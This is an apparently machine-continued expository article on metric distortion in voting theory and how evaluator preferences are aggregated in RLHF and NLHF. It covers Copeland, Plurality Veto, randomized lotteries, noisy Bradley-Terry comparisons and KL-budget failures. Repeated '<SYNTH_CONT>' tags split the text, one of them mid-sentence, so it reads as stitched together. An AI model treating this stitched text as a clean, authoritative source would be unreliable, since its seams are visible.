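Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl introduced metric distortion in 2015 and showed that the Copeland rule always picks an output whose total distance from the evaluators is at most 5 times that of the best output. For any other output B, the Copeland winner A either beats B by majority or beats some output M that beats B. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026), in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, give a short argument that if one output beats another by majority, its total distance is at most the other's plus twice the best output's. If B is the best output and C is total distance, then C(M) is at most 3 × C(B), and C(A) is at most C(M) + 2 × C(B), so C(A) is at most 5 × C(B).

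The three also conjectured that a fixed choice could achieve a loss of 3, and that the Ranked Pairs rule would achieve it. This rule accepts majority wins from the largest to the smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and picks the output that remains unbeaten. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, 2017) constructed rankings on which the loss of Ranked Pairs approaches 5, no better than Copeland's.

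Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, reduced the bound to 2 + √5, or about 4.236. Their rule accepts an output if, for every rival, it has a win rate of at least 38% against either that rival or some third output that itself wins 62% against that rival. They also proved that an output has a loss of at most 3 if the evaluators can be matched to one another in a particular way. They couldn't prove that such an output always exists, though computer checks on small elections found no exception. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that one does in 2020, and two years later Kizilkaya and Kempe published Plurality Veto, a much simpler rule that always finds one.

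Plurality Veto first gives each output a point for every evaluator who ranks it first. The evaluators then take turns removing one point from whichever output they like least among those that still have points. There are as many vetoes as points, and the last output to lose its points wins. Here is the rule applied to the 100 evaluators whose majorities ran in a circle:

| Points left | X | Y | Z |
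|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| After the 40 who rank X, Y, Z | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| After the 35 who rank Y, Z, X | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| After the first 20 who rank Z, X, Y | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the last 5 who rank Z, X, Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first group removes all 25 of Z's points and then turns to Y, its next least favorite. X lasts longest and wins, as it does if the three groups vote in any other order. The Borda rule picked Y from the same rankings.

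The vetoes themselves supply the matching. Each one pairs an evaluator i with an evaluator j whose first-place vote i cancels. Write f(j) for j's favorite, which is the output that loses the point. Because X still had points at that moment, i likes X at least as much as f(j). If B is the best output, then

d(i, X) ≤ d(i, f(j)) ≤ d(i, B) + d(B, j) + d(j, f(j)) ≤ d(i, B) + 2 × d(j, B)

The middle step applies the triangle inequality twice, and the last holds because j's favorite is no farther from j than B is. Every evaluator vetoes once and has their first-place vote canceled once, so averaging over all pairs gives C(X) ≤ 3 × C(B).

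### Lotteries and the data they need

Picking an evaluator at random and using their favorite output gives an expected average distance of at most 3 − 2/n times the optimum with n evaluators, slightly less than 3. A rule can do much better only if it sometimes picks outputs that are nobody's favorite. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows this with outputs arranged in a star. Suppose each of 100 evaluators has a different favorite, ranks the same compromise second, and is 0.5 away from both. The other evaluators' favorites lie on the far side of the compromise, 1.5 away. The average distance is 0.5 to the compromise and 1.49 to each favorite, so any rule that always picks somebody's favorite, as Plurality Veto does, gives an average distance 2.98 times the optimum.

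For years nobody could guarantee a loss any fixed amount below 3. Charikar and colleagues brought the guarantee down to 2.753 by mixing two lotteries. One is the maximal lottery, whose loss gets close to 3 only when almost half of the evaluators are clustered tightly around the best output. The other does well in exactly those cases. In August 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) lowered the figure to 2.5, and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) lowered it to 2.1441.

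The best bound is now 2.1248. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved it in September by generalizing stable lotteries, in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. The main ideas of the analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126, so the bound can barely be improved using rankings alone under this assumption.

For AI, the kind of data a rule requires may matter more. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives the limits for rules that use only pairwise results, and Cai and colleagues give the limit for groups of three.

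| What the developer knows | Best loss that a lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Which output wins each pair by majority | 4 |
| The win rate in each pair | 3 |
| How often each output is the favorite in each group of three | 7/3, or about 2.33 |
| Every evaluator's full ranking | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Even unlimited pairwise choices, the usual data for RLHF, can't bring the guarantee below 3. Asking evaluators to pick the best of three would lower it to 7/3. But 100 outputs form 161,700 groups of three, compared with 4,950 pairs.

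A lottery over many outputs is also hard to check, because any of them might appear. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) showed that drawing with equal probability from a short list of fixed length can keep the loss below 3. Seddighin and Seddighin then proved in November that two outputs are enough if their probabilities may differ. In general the improvement is far too small to matter, but it is useful when a large share r of evaluators rank the same output first. The loss is then at most 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²), which is 2.85 for a quarter of the evaluators and 7/3 for half. No lottery over two outputs can guarantee a loss below 7/3 in every case.

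### When rankings contain errors

These results assume that evaluators always rank nearer outputs higher. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) allows for mistakes. In its main example, the odds that evaluator i ranks x above y are [d(i, y)/d(i, x)]^θ, where a larger θ means fewer mistakes. Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model used in earlier sections, only the ratio of the two distances matters. An evaluator therefore misranks outputs at distances 1 and 2 as often as outputs at distances 100 and 200.

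When θ is 2 and there are many evaluators, Copeland's loss is at most 2, down from 5. The loss from using a random evaluator's favorite, which was below 3 without errors, now grows at least in proportion to √m. For example, suppose every evaluator is at a distance of 1 from a good output and 10 from each of 100 bad ones. The good output beats any particular bad one 99% of the time, but with 100 chances for a mistake, some bad output comes first in half of the rankings. A random evaluator's favorite is therefore at a distance of 5.5 on average, while Copeland and Borda reliably pick the good output, at a distance of 1.

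Plurality Veto's loss also grows, at least as fast as the cube root of m. It uses only first places and a few last places, so its errors don't tend to cancel out as they do in a rule that counts every pairwise comparison. The Borda rule's loss can reach 2m − 1 when rankings are perfect, but it stays below a constant at this level of noise. For a developer with many candidates and careless evaluators, Copeland is therefore safer than the rule with the best guarantee when rankings are perfect.

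### Ranking all the outputs

Some applications, such as leaderboards and lists of suggestions, need a complete ranking. In August 2026, Kizilkaya and colleagues extended metric distortion to this task. Each evaluator gives every position a weight, and the weights never increase from first place to last. To measure how bad a ranking is for an evaluator, the method multiplies the evaluator's distance to each output by the weight of that output's position, then adds the results.

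Losses can compound when a ranking is built by picking a winner, removing it and repeating. Even if each pick is within a factor of β of the best remaining output, the complete ranking can be worse than the optimum by a factor of 2β. Repeating a weighted version of Plurality Veto avoids this and stays within a factor of 3 of the optimum if the developer knows everyone's weights for the places in the ranking. If the weights are unknown but the same for everyone, repeating ordinary Plurality Veto stays within a factor of 1 + 2(w₁ − wₘ)/w₁, where w₁ and wₘ are the weights of the first and last places. This factor is 2 when last place matters half as much as first.

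If evaluators have different weights and the developer doesn't know them, the loss is unbounded. The original problem of unequal stakes returns, because one user may look only at the first suggestion while another hardly cares about the list at all. Requiring each evaluator's weights to add up to 1 makes the loss finite, but no method can guarantee a loss below m/2.

### Utilities from shared features

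Ge and colleagues assume that evaluators care about d features, and that each output has a certain amount of each. An evaluator's utility for an output is the inner product of two lists of numbers:

uᵢ(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d

Here a₁ is how much evaluator i cares about the first feature and x₁ is how much of it the output has. Suppose the features are brevity, detail and warmth. If an evaluator's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and an output has amounts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the evaluator's utility for that output is 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.59.

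The guarantees depend on three conditions. The weights and amounts cannot be negative. Each evaluator's weights must add up to 1, as must each output's amounts. Finally, each evaluator's weights must equal some mix of the available outputs' feature lists, which means the outputs are varied enough to cover what people want.

Under these conditions, everyone's favorite output is worth at least 1/d to them, regardless of the number of outputs. If an output's amounts exactly matched an evaluator's weights, its utility would be the sum of the squared weights, which is at least 1/d because the d weights add up to 1. This hypothetical output is a mixture of real ones, so some real output must be at least as good for that evaluator.

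Ge and colleagues also prove that a single lottery gives every evaluator at least 1/d without using any rankings. Its probabilities maximize the product of the d average feature amounts. If each feature has a specialist output, an equal draw among the specialists does this. If this lottery replaces the uniform draw in the stable lottery rule, with shortlists of √d outputs, the loss is at most 2√d. No lottery can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √d. With 100 features, the loss is at most 20 even for a million outputs, compared with at most 2,000 under unit-sum.

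Fixed choices again do much worse. For each feature, the best rule that Ge and colleagues found keeps the output with the most of that feature, then applies plurality to these finalists. With d features, its loss is at most of order d³, while no fixed choice can do better than order d². With ten features, its proven guarantee is only about a thousandth of the best average utility.

Duplicates don't weaken these guarantees. A paraphrase of B has the same features and the same utility as B, so adding it doesn't lower B's utility the way it did under unit-sum. Individual rules can still be vulnerable to duplicates. The harmonic rule gives some probability to every output on the list, so enough copies of a bad output can make the rule's loss arbitrarily large even when d is small.

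All of this requires the developer to know the outputs' features, perhaps from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. If the developer knows only the number of features, d, drawing from stable shortlists of 2d outputs keeps the loss below 4d. With 100 features, that bound is 400, compared with 20 when the features are known. Nobody knows whether a fixed choice can have any guarantee that depends only on d when the features are unknown.

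Known features also make each comparison more informative. An evaluator who prefers x to y must have weights that give x the higher utility, which rules out some possible weights. The average utility of an output depends only on the average of everyone's weights, so a computer can search the averages that remain possible and find the lottery with the smallest worst-case loss. Ge and colleagues tried this on film ratings, with 100 users and 25 films at a time, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. Their method outperformed the standard rules, and the worst-case loss fell as they used more features, although the theoretical limit rises with d. These tests show how much rankings reveal if the model is true, but not that it is true, since the researchers fitted the film data to the model's conditions before running the rules.

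### Do AI outputs fit either structure?

The triangle inequality awkwardly implies that if I like x and y, and you like x, then you must like y fairly well. Your distance to y can't exceed the sum of your distance to x, my distance to x, and my distance to y. If each of those three distances is 1, your distance to y is at most 3.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the candidates are peanut noodles and tomato pasta. Of 100 evaluators, 99 get a disutility of 1 from the noodles and 1.1 from the pasta. The last one has a peanut allergy and gets a disutility of 1 from the pasta and 1,000 from the noodles. Given the other values, the triangle inequality would limit this person's disutility from the noodles to 3.1. Because 99% of evaluators prefer the noodles, the metric guarantee would limit their average disutility to 1.02 times that of the pasta. The actual averages are 10.99 for the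 noodles and 1.099 for the pasta, a ratio of 10.

Distances suit disagreements about style better, because people who agree about one text's length or formality will probably agree about another's. Even then, Gkatzelis and colleagues note that the inequality can fail if dissatisfaction grows faster than distance. If we square the distances in the even split, the two averages become 2.5 and 0.5, so the average for A is 5 times the average for B instead of 3 times.

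Cai and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a rule that does well in every space consistent with the rankings is unlikely to behave unreasonably, whether or not a particular space describes reality. This is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that preferences lie on a left-right line or in a few dimensions, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the space. It doesn't help with the noodles, because no space has distances that match those costs.

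Shared features avoid this objection. The evaluator with the allergy can put all their weight on a "peanut-free" feature. But this weight can't exceed 1, so they can't have more at stake than an evaluator who cares only about warmth. Ge and colleagues describe this condition as giving evaluators equal influence, and they show that the loss is unbounded without such limits. Using features removes the dependence on m, but it still puts evaluators on a common scale, even though they may not have equal amounts at stake.

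The other conditions also exclude some ordinary cases. Because amounts can't be negative, a feature can't please some evaluators and annoy others, so length has to be split into two features, brevity and detail. Because each output's amounts add up to 1, no answer can have more of everything than another. To represent an answer that is worse overall, the developer has to add a feature that nobody values, such as padding. And because utility is a sum, clarity adds the same utility to an explanation whether it is right or wrong. More features can capture some of these interactions, but the guarantee weakens as the number of features, d, grows. With 1,024 features, the bound is 64 if the developer knows them and 4,096 otherwise.

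### Rules that work under either assumption

A developer who can't tell whether utilities follow distances could look for a rule that also has a guarantee under unit-sum, because the best rules for one assumption can fail badly under the other. Plurality Veto may pick an output that a handful of evaluators rank first and everyone else ranks second. If the others care only about their favorites, that output is worth almost nothing, and the loss under unit-sum grows with the number of evaluators. The harmonic and stable lottery rules fail when utilities follow distances, because they sometimes pick an output that everybody ranks last, which could be arbitrarily far away.

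Gkatzelis and colleagues designed two rules that avoid both failures. Pruned Plurality Veto removes outputs with very few first-place votes and applies Plurality Veto to the rest. The developer chooses a small number ε that sets the threshold. The loss is at most 9 + ε under distances and (6 + ε)m²/ε under unit-sum. Plain plurality loses at most 2m − 1 under distances and m² under unit-sum. Its guarantees are at least as good on both counts when there are five outputs or fewer, so Pruned Plurality Veto is worthwhile only when there are more.

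Their lottery, Truncated Harmonic, does better. It starts with the Plurality Veto winner and then picks an evaluator at random. It usually keeps the winner, but with probability at most ε/6 it switches to an output this evaluator ranks higher, favoring those near the top of their ranking. Its loss is at most 3 + ε under distances and, for a fixed ε, of order √m × ln m under unit-sum. Both bounds are close to the best guarantees of specialized rules, apart from the recent lotteries that go below 3. For the evaluators whose majorities ran in a circle, with ε set to 1, it picks X about 93% of the time, Z 4% and Y 3%.

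Neither rule protects the evaluator with the peanut allergy, because both assumptions limit how much more one person can lose than the others. Pruned Plurality Veto picks the noodles. With ε set to 1, Truncated Harmonic picks the pasta only about once in 900 draws.

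## The case for reading strength of preference from noisy comparisons

Common scales, distances and shared features all limit how much more one evaluator can have at stake than another. Each limit is assumed, because error-free rankings contain no information about stakes. Gölz and colleagues look for that information in evaluators' mistakes, which should be rarer when the difference in utility between two outputs is large.

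In the earlier question about the two medicines, we can rescale the utilities so that the largest is 1. The fifty evaluators who take the medicines then have utility 1 for the detailed output B, and the fifty who like brevity have utility 0.001 for the short output A. With a sharpness β of 5, the first fifty pick B 99.3% of the time, while the others pick A only 50.1% of the time. B therefore wins about 75% of all comparisons, whereas the outputs would have tied if everyone had chosen without error.

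### What the model assumes

Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that evaluator's own utilities, and that β is the same for everybody. The first assumption is weaker than unit-sum or unit-range, since utilities on either of those scales also lie between 0 and 1. Evaluators may otherwise disagree in any way. Each may answer only one comparison, so the developer can't estimate anyone's utilities separately. This section leaves out the KL budget, so the developer may choose any lottery over the m outputs.

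If a developer could ask one person the same question many times and get a fresh answer each time, the developer could use the Bradley-Terry model to recover that person's utilities, apart from a constant added to all of them. But a win rate mixes the answers of many people. This mixing would be harmless if the chance of winning rose linearly with the utility gap. Gölz and colleagues took inspiration from a simpler model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, in which each person votes for one output with a probability equal to its utility. Someone with utilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 votes for the three outputs 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With enough voters, each output's share of the vote is its average utility, so the best output is the one with the most votes.

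The logistic curve bends, however. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the better output's chance of winning from 50% to 62.2%. A gap ten times as large raises it to 99.3%, an increase only about four times as large. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones, but not in proportion to their strength. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any curve that isn't a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average utility. How much a developer can lose depends on how sharply the curve bends.

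### Why reward fitting gives the Borda order

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that RLHF's fitted rewards follow the Borda order when comparisons are unlimited and every output has its own reward. Let σ(t) be the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), P(x, y) the win rate of x against y, and r(x) the fitted reward of x. Suppose every pair comes up equally often.

1. The fit chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, a small change in r(x) can't improve matters, so the derivative with respect to r(x) is zero. That derivative is proportional to the sum, over all other outputs y, of P(x, y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)).
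2. The fitted win rates of x against the other outputs therefore have the same total as its actual win rates, even if individual ones are wrong.
3. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all outputs z, including x itself. The term for x is σ(0), or ½, so f(r(x)) equals x's total win rate plus ½.
4. Every term of f increases with t. An output with a higher total win rate must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse is also true.

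Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The proof doesn't depend on how evaluators choose, so the result holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as long as a best fit with finite rewards exists.

The fit can get individual pairs wrong and still match each output's average win rate, because the errors against different opponents cancel. For the evaluators whose majorities ran in a circle, the fitted rewards are about 0.07 for X, 0.13 for Y and −0.20 for Z, which rank the outputs in Borda order. These rewards imply that X wins 48% of its comparisons with Y, although it actually wins 65%.

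If some outputs appear more often than others, the average for an output gives more weight to the outputs it is compared with most often. Some developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule.

### From win rates to average utility

To connect win rates to average utility, Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. Two slopes matter. One is h = β/4, the slope of the curve at a utility gap of zero, where it is steepest. The other is k = σ(β) − ½, the average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. At β = 5, h is 1.25 and k is 0.493. Their lemma says that for any outputs x and y,

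k × W(x) − h × W(y) ≤ P(x, y) − ½ ≤ h × W(x) − k × W(y)

where W is average utility, as before. To prove the right-hand side, take one evaluator whose utility gap between x and y is g = u(x) − u(y).

- If g is zero or more, the curve flattens as g grows, so it stays below its tangent at zero. The chance that x wins exceeds ½ by at most h × g, which is h × u(x) − h × u(y). Since k is no larger than h and utilities aren't negative, this is at most h × u(x) − k × u(y).
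- If g is negative, the curve stays below the straight line that joins its points at −1 and 0. The excess over ½ is then at most k × g, which is k × u(x) − k × u(y), and this is also at most h × u(x) − k × u(y).

Averaging over all evaluators gives the right-hand side, and swapping x and y gives the left.

The guarantee for maximal lotteries now takes two lines. A maximal lottery p wins at least half of its comparisons against any other lottery, including one that always produces the best output. Applying the right-hand side of the lemma to that match gives

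0 ≤ h × W(p) − k × W(best output)

and therefore

W(best output) / W(p) ≤ h/k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This factor, D(β), is the most that a maximal lottery can lose.

| Sharpness β | Chance that the better output wins at a gap of 1 | Worst loss D(β) | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
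| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The formula doesn't include the number of outputs, so a β of 5 guarantees 39% of the best average however many outputs there are. Under unit-sum, the best lottery for a million outputs could guarantee no more than 1/500 of the best average. The developer can compute the lottery without knowing β, but needs β to know what the lottery guarantees. Gölz and colleagues show that the same factor holds for NLHF under a KL budget.

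More noise improves the factor, because the logistic curve is almost straight over a small range. But the noise also makes win rates harder to estimate. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 produces a 62.2% win rate, and about 17 comparisons are enough for the 12-point edge to equal one standard error. With a noisier β = 0.1, the same gap produces a 50.25% win rate, and reaching one standard error takes 40,000 comparisons. For a finite number of evaluators, the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove is weakened by an error term that grows in proportion to 1/β as β shrinks.

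### What Borda and other rules lose

Without a KL budget, RLHF ends up always producing the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues apply the lemma twice to bound the Borda rule's loss by D(β)², which is of order β². They also show that the loss can come close to β when β is large. Alipour and Goyal narrowed the gap between these bounds in 2026 by proving that the loss is at most 2 × D(β), which is the tighter upper bound once β exceeds about 3.8. At β = 5, the two papers' results put Borda's worst loss between 3.48 and 5.07, compared with 2.53 for a maximal lottery. At β = 10, it is between 8.03 and 10.

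Borda does worse because it judges outputs through third parties. The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues uses three types of evaluator, and at β = 5 a version of it looks like this:

| Evaluators | Utility of J | Utility of K | Utility of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15.4% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The rest | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

J and L each tie with K. Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve K, and that the third group likes L very slightly more than the table shows. L then has the highest average win rate, so Borda picks it, although J is worth 3.4 times as much. Evaluators who compared J with L directly would choose J 59% of the time, but hardly anyone sees that pair.

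Leaderboards face the same risk. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so some opponents count for more than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could give users much less utility on average than another model on the list.

Alipour and Goyal also consider evaluators who rank the whole list. In their model, an evaluator sees each utility with random error and ranks the outputs by the result. The errors are distributed so that each pair still obeys the Bradley-Terry model. Copeland then has the same upper bound as Borda, 2 × D(β), so a developer who keeps only the majority's choice for each pair still has a guarantee. This reverses the results for error-free rankings under unit-sum, where plurality did far better than Borda or Copeland.

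Plurality performs poorly because good outputs split the vote. Suppose there are 101 outputs and β is 5. A minority of 2% of evaluators value one output at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 98% value that output at 0 and each of the other hundred at 1. Random errors scatter the majority's first places evenly over those hundred outputs, so each gets just under 1% of first places. The minority's favorite gets 1.2% and wins, although its average utility is 0.02 and that of every other output is 0.98. Picking a random evaluator's favorite can lose a factor close to m when β is large. Plurality Veto, the best fixed choice when utilities follow distances, can lose a factor of at least β × ln m / 6 for a wide range of β.

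Nobody knows how well the best rule that always picks a single output can do in this model. Alipour and Goyal prove that if such a rule uses only win rates, rounded to some fixed precision, its worst loss is at least about 5β/8 when β is large, compared with about β/2 for the maximal lottery.

### An even split that unlimited data can't resolve

No other rule can improve on D(β) when there are many outputs and each evaluator answers a single comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every pair ties. At β = 5, let 19.9% of evaluators value only output a, at 1. The others value a at 0 and every other output at 0.1. When evaluators compare a with another output, the first group picks a 99.3% of the time and the second group picks it 37.8% of the time:

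0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.5

Everyone values all the other outputs equally, so those outputs also tie with one another. Output a has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. Output a is therefore worth about 2.5 times as much as any other, but the win rates don't reflect this difference. The ratio is nearly as large as the lemma allows, because the first group is at the far end of the curve and the second is close to its steepest point. If the 0.1 shrinks toward zero and the group sizes change to preserve the ties, the ratio rises to a limit of D(5).

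More data doesn't help. The answer about any pair is a fair coin flip, so even a million evaluators' answers would have the same distribution whichever output were the valuable one. Any rule must give at least one of the m outputs a probability of 1/m or less, and that output could be a. With 100 outputs, the rule's average utility is then at most 0.081, and a is worth 2.45 times that. Brodkey and colleagues show that the developer can't avoid this by choosing each new pair based on earlier answers, or by giving different lotteries to different users when nothing known about the users relates to their preferences.

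With two comparisons per evaluator, a developer who can link answers from the same person could identify output a, even though its win rates are ordinary. If an evaluator's answers are independent once their utilities are fixed, someone who picks a over one output will pick it over a second 62% of the time, compared with 50% for every other output. The rate is higher for a because the people who pick it once are disproportionately the ones who love it.

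The standard rules don't use such links. Suppose the second group's 0.1 rises by a tiny amount, so that output a narrowly loses to every other output. Gölz and colleagues prove that any rule that gives such an output a probability of at most 1/m still has a worst loss of at least D(β), however many comparisons each evaluator answers. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules. To do better here, a rule must favor an output that a majority rejects in every comparison, and few developers would be comfortable defending that.

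When A and B each win half the comparisons, the loss could be unlimited without the model, but is modest under it. If β is 5, the lemma implies that neither average can be more than 2.53 times the other, so choosing A loses at most that factor. A coin toss loses at most a factor of 1.43. Under unit-sum, the corresponding figures were 3 and 1.5.

The ratio makes some of these losses look more serious than they are. It gets closest to 2.53 when nearly everyone finds all the outputs almost worthless. At β = 5, the averages of two tied outputs differ by at most about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, and when they differ by that much, their ratio is only about 2. Alipour and Goyal consider it a weakness of the framework that evaluators in the model respond to differences between utilities while distortion compares averages by their ratio. The guarantee also needs a meaningful zero, as it did under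 unit-sum, and we can't infer where zero is from comparisons.

### A shared sharpness compares people

In the Bradley-Terry model, the sharpness β only multiplies the utility gap, so an evaluator with a gap of 1 and a sharpness of 0.1 gives the same answers as one with a gap of 0.02 and a sharpness of 5. A developer who assumes that everyone has the same β attributes all differences in reliability to differences in utility, and an evaluator who is merely careless looks indifferent.

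Suppose 90 of 100 evaluators prefer B to A by a gap of 1 but rush through the task with a β of 0.1, so they pick B only 52.5% of the time. The other ten prefer A by the same gap and answer carefully, with a β of 5, which is enough for A to win 52.7% of all comparisons. B's average utility is 0.9 and A's is 0.1, so choosing A loses a factor of 9, although the guaranteed bound for β = 5 is 2.53.

Carelessness isn't the only cause. People who take two medicines may have more at stake than anyone else and still be unable to tell which answer is correct, in which case their choices will be close to random. An evaluator's hesitation can come from haste, ignorance or indifference, and only indifference says anything about utility. (Whitfill and Slocum's wider objection, that how often people choose an output doesn't measure its importance, applies even to a single evaluator.)

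A shared β therefore makes one person's utilities comparable with another's, as a common total did under unit-sum. Evaluators' β values don't have to match exactly, because the proof of the lemma still works with the largest β in h and the smallest β in k. When everyone's β lies between 2.5 and 5, the worst loss rises from 2.53 to only 2.95. When some evaluators' β is as low as 0.1, the bound is 50. A developer could rely on the guarantee if evaluators were similarly attentive and informed, but it is poorly suited to a crowd that mixes experts with people clicking quickly.

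### Why the guarantee disappears when choices are consistent

As β grows, the logistic curve approaches a step. Small and large gaps then produce the same choice almost every time, so win rates no longer show how strong a preference is. D(β) grows like β/2, without limit, and Brodkey and colleagues write that the theory gives no guarantee for perfectly consistent evaluators.

β depends on the largest gap in the population, because the model sets that gap to at most 1. Gölz and colleagues suggest that evaluators might choose their least preferred output over their most preferred one 1% of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a loss of at most 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But the 1% has to apply to the largest gap anyone has. If evaluators already choose the output they prefer 99% of the time at a tenth of that gap, β is 46 and the bound on the loss is 23.

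The medicines example shows how quickly this can happen. At the start of this section, people who liked brevity chose between the answers almost at random, because their stake was a thousandth of the largest one. If they instead pick the short answer, A, 99.3% of the time, then on a scale where the largest gap is 1, β is 5,000 and the worst loss is a factor of 2,500. With 51 people who like brevity and 49 who take the medicines, A wins 50.7% of the comparisons, and choosing it loses a factor of about 960. The noise protected the people with most at stake only while those with little at stake chose almost at random.

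For a short list of outputs, the guarantee stops being useful well before that. Picking uniformly at random from five outputs loses at most a factor of 5 in average utility, whatever evaluators say, and D(β) reaches 5 when β is about 10. Above that level, the maximal lottery has a weaker guarantee than a random pick that ignores the comparisons. Training evaluators to answer more consistently raises β, so each comparison reflects someone's preference more reliably, but the guarantee about average utility gets weaker.

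## Whether standard RLHF serves evaluators well on average

The guarantees from noisy comparisons apply when the developer can choose any lottery over the outputs. In practice a KL budget keeps the trained policy near a reference policy, and researchers disagree about how much RLHF can lose under that restriction. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with the sharpness β, and that it can be unbounded if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently. NLHF never loses more than D(β) in either case. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner" whose exponential loss comes from badly matched data. The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems are compatible. It isn't yet known which theorem's conditions hold in real training.

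### How the KL budget can make RLHF fail

Here is a small version of the construction that Gölz and colleagues use. One hundred evaluators with a β of 5 compare three outputs:

| Evaluators | Utility of R | Utility of S | Utility of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

1. Nearly all comparisons involve T. R and S each meet T 200 times for every time they meet each other.
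2. S does slightly better against T than R does. The 97 rarely pick either one over T (1.8% of the time for R and 0.7% for S). The other three almost always pick S over T, but they toss a coin between R and T. Overall, S wins 3.6% of its comparisons with T, and R wins 3.2%.
3. In direct comparisons, R beats S 71% of the time. No single reward function can reproduce all three win rates, because the results against T imply that R should beat S only 47% of the time.
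4. The fit favors the pairs with the most data. It gives T a reward of 0, S a reward of −3.31 and R a reward of −3.36, which implies that R beats S 49% of the time. The error on this pair costs the fit very little, since only one comparison in 401 is between R and S.
5. The reference policy produces R and S almost half the time each and T almost never. Suppose the KL budget is 1. Always producing S uses ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does always producing R. If T's reference probability is small enough, the budget allows hardly any T.
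6. Training therefore has to choose between R and S, and it picks S because S has the higher reward. The average utility is 0.03, when R would have given 0.194. The loss is a factor of about 6.5.

Without the budget, the same rewards would have led to T, the best output. The mistake about R and S does harm only because the budget forces a choice between them. NLHF would pick R, since it uses the win rate between R and S directly.

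The loss grows exponentially with β because the minority needed to put S ahead of R can shrink. When evaluators are more consistent, the majority almost never picks R or S over T, so a tiny minority is enough. At β = 10, if R has a utility of 0.1 for the majority and T appears in an even larger share of comparisons, two evaluators in 10,000 are enough. S then has an average utility of 0.0002 and R about 0.1, a ratio of 500, while D(10) is only 5.

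Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues define an implied reward for each output, proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. DPO fits this implied reward with the same objective that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, so both methods end with the same policy.

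### How chains of comparisons mislead the fit

The unbounded loss needs no tight budget. It arises when evaluators mostly compare each output with its neighbors in a sequence. Gölz and colleagues start with an output that three equal groups all value at ⅓. To make the next output, they take the group that likes the current one most and reduce its utility to zero, then give the other two groups a little less than half of that amount each. With β = 5, the sequence begins like this:

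| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each output beats the one before it because two groups gain and one loses, and the logistic curve underweights the large loss. If nearly all comparisons are between neighboring outputs, the fitted rewards rise along the whole sequence. RLHF then picks the last output, and average utility falls toward zero as the sequence gets longer.

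The Borda bounds from the previous section don't apply here, because the proof that RLHF follows the Borda order requires every pair to come up equally often, or at least the two members of each pair to be drawn independently. A developer could produce a chain similar to this one by asking evaluators to compare each new version of a model with the previous one.

### Why NLHF keeps its factor under any budget

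NLHF's guarantee holds for every reference policy and every KL budget. P(p, q) is the chance that an output from policy p beats an output from policy q, averaged over evaluators.

1. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a permitted policy, and the first player's score is P(p, q) − ½. Both have the same options, and swapping their policies reverses the sign of the score.
2. If the set of permitted policies is closed and convex, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. By symmetry the game's value is zero, so some permitted policy p wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival. This is the policy that NLHF looks for.
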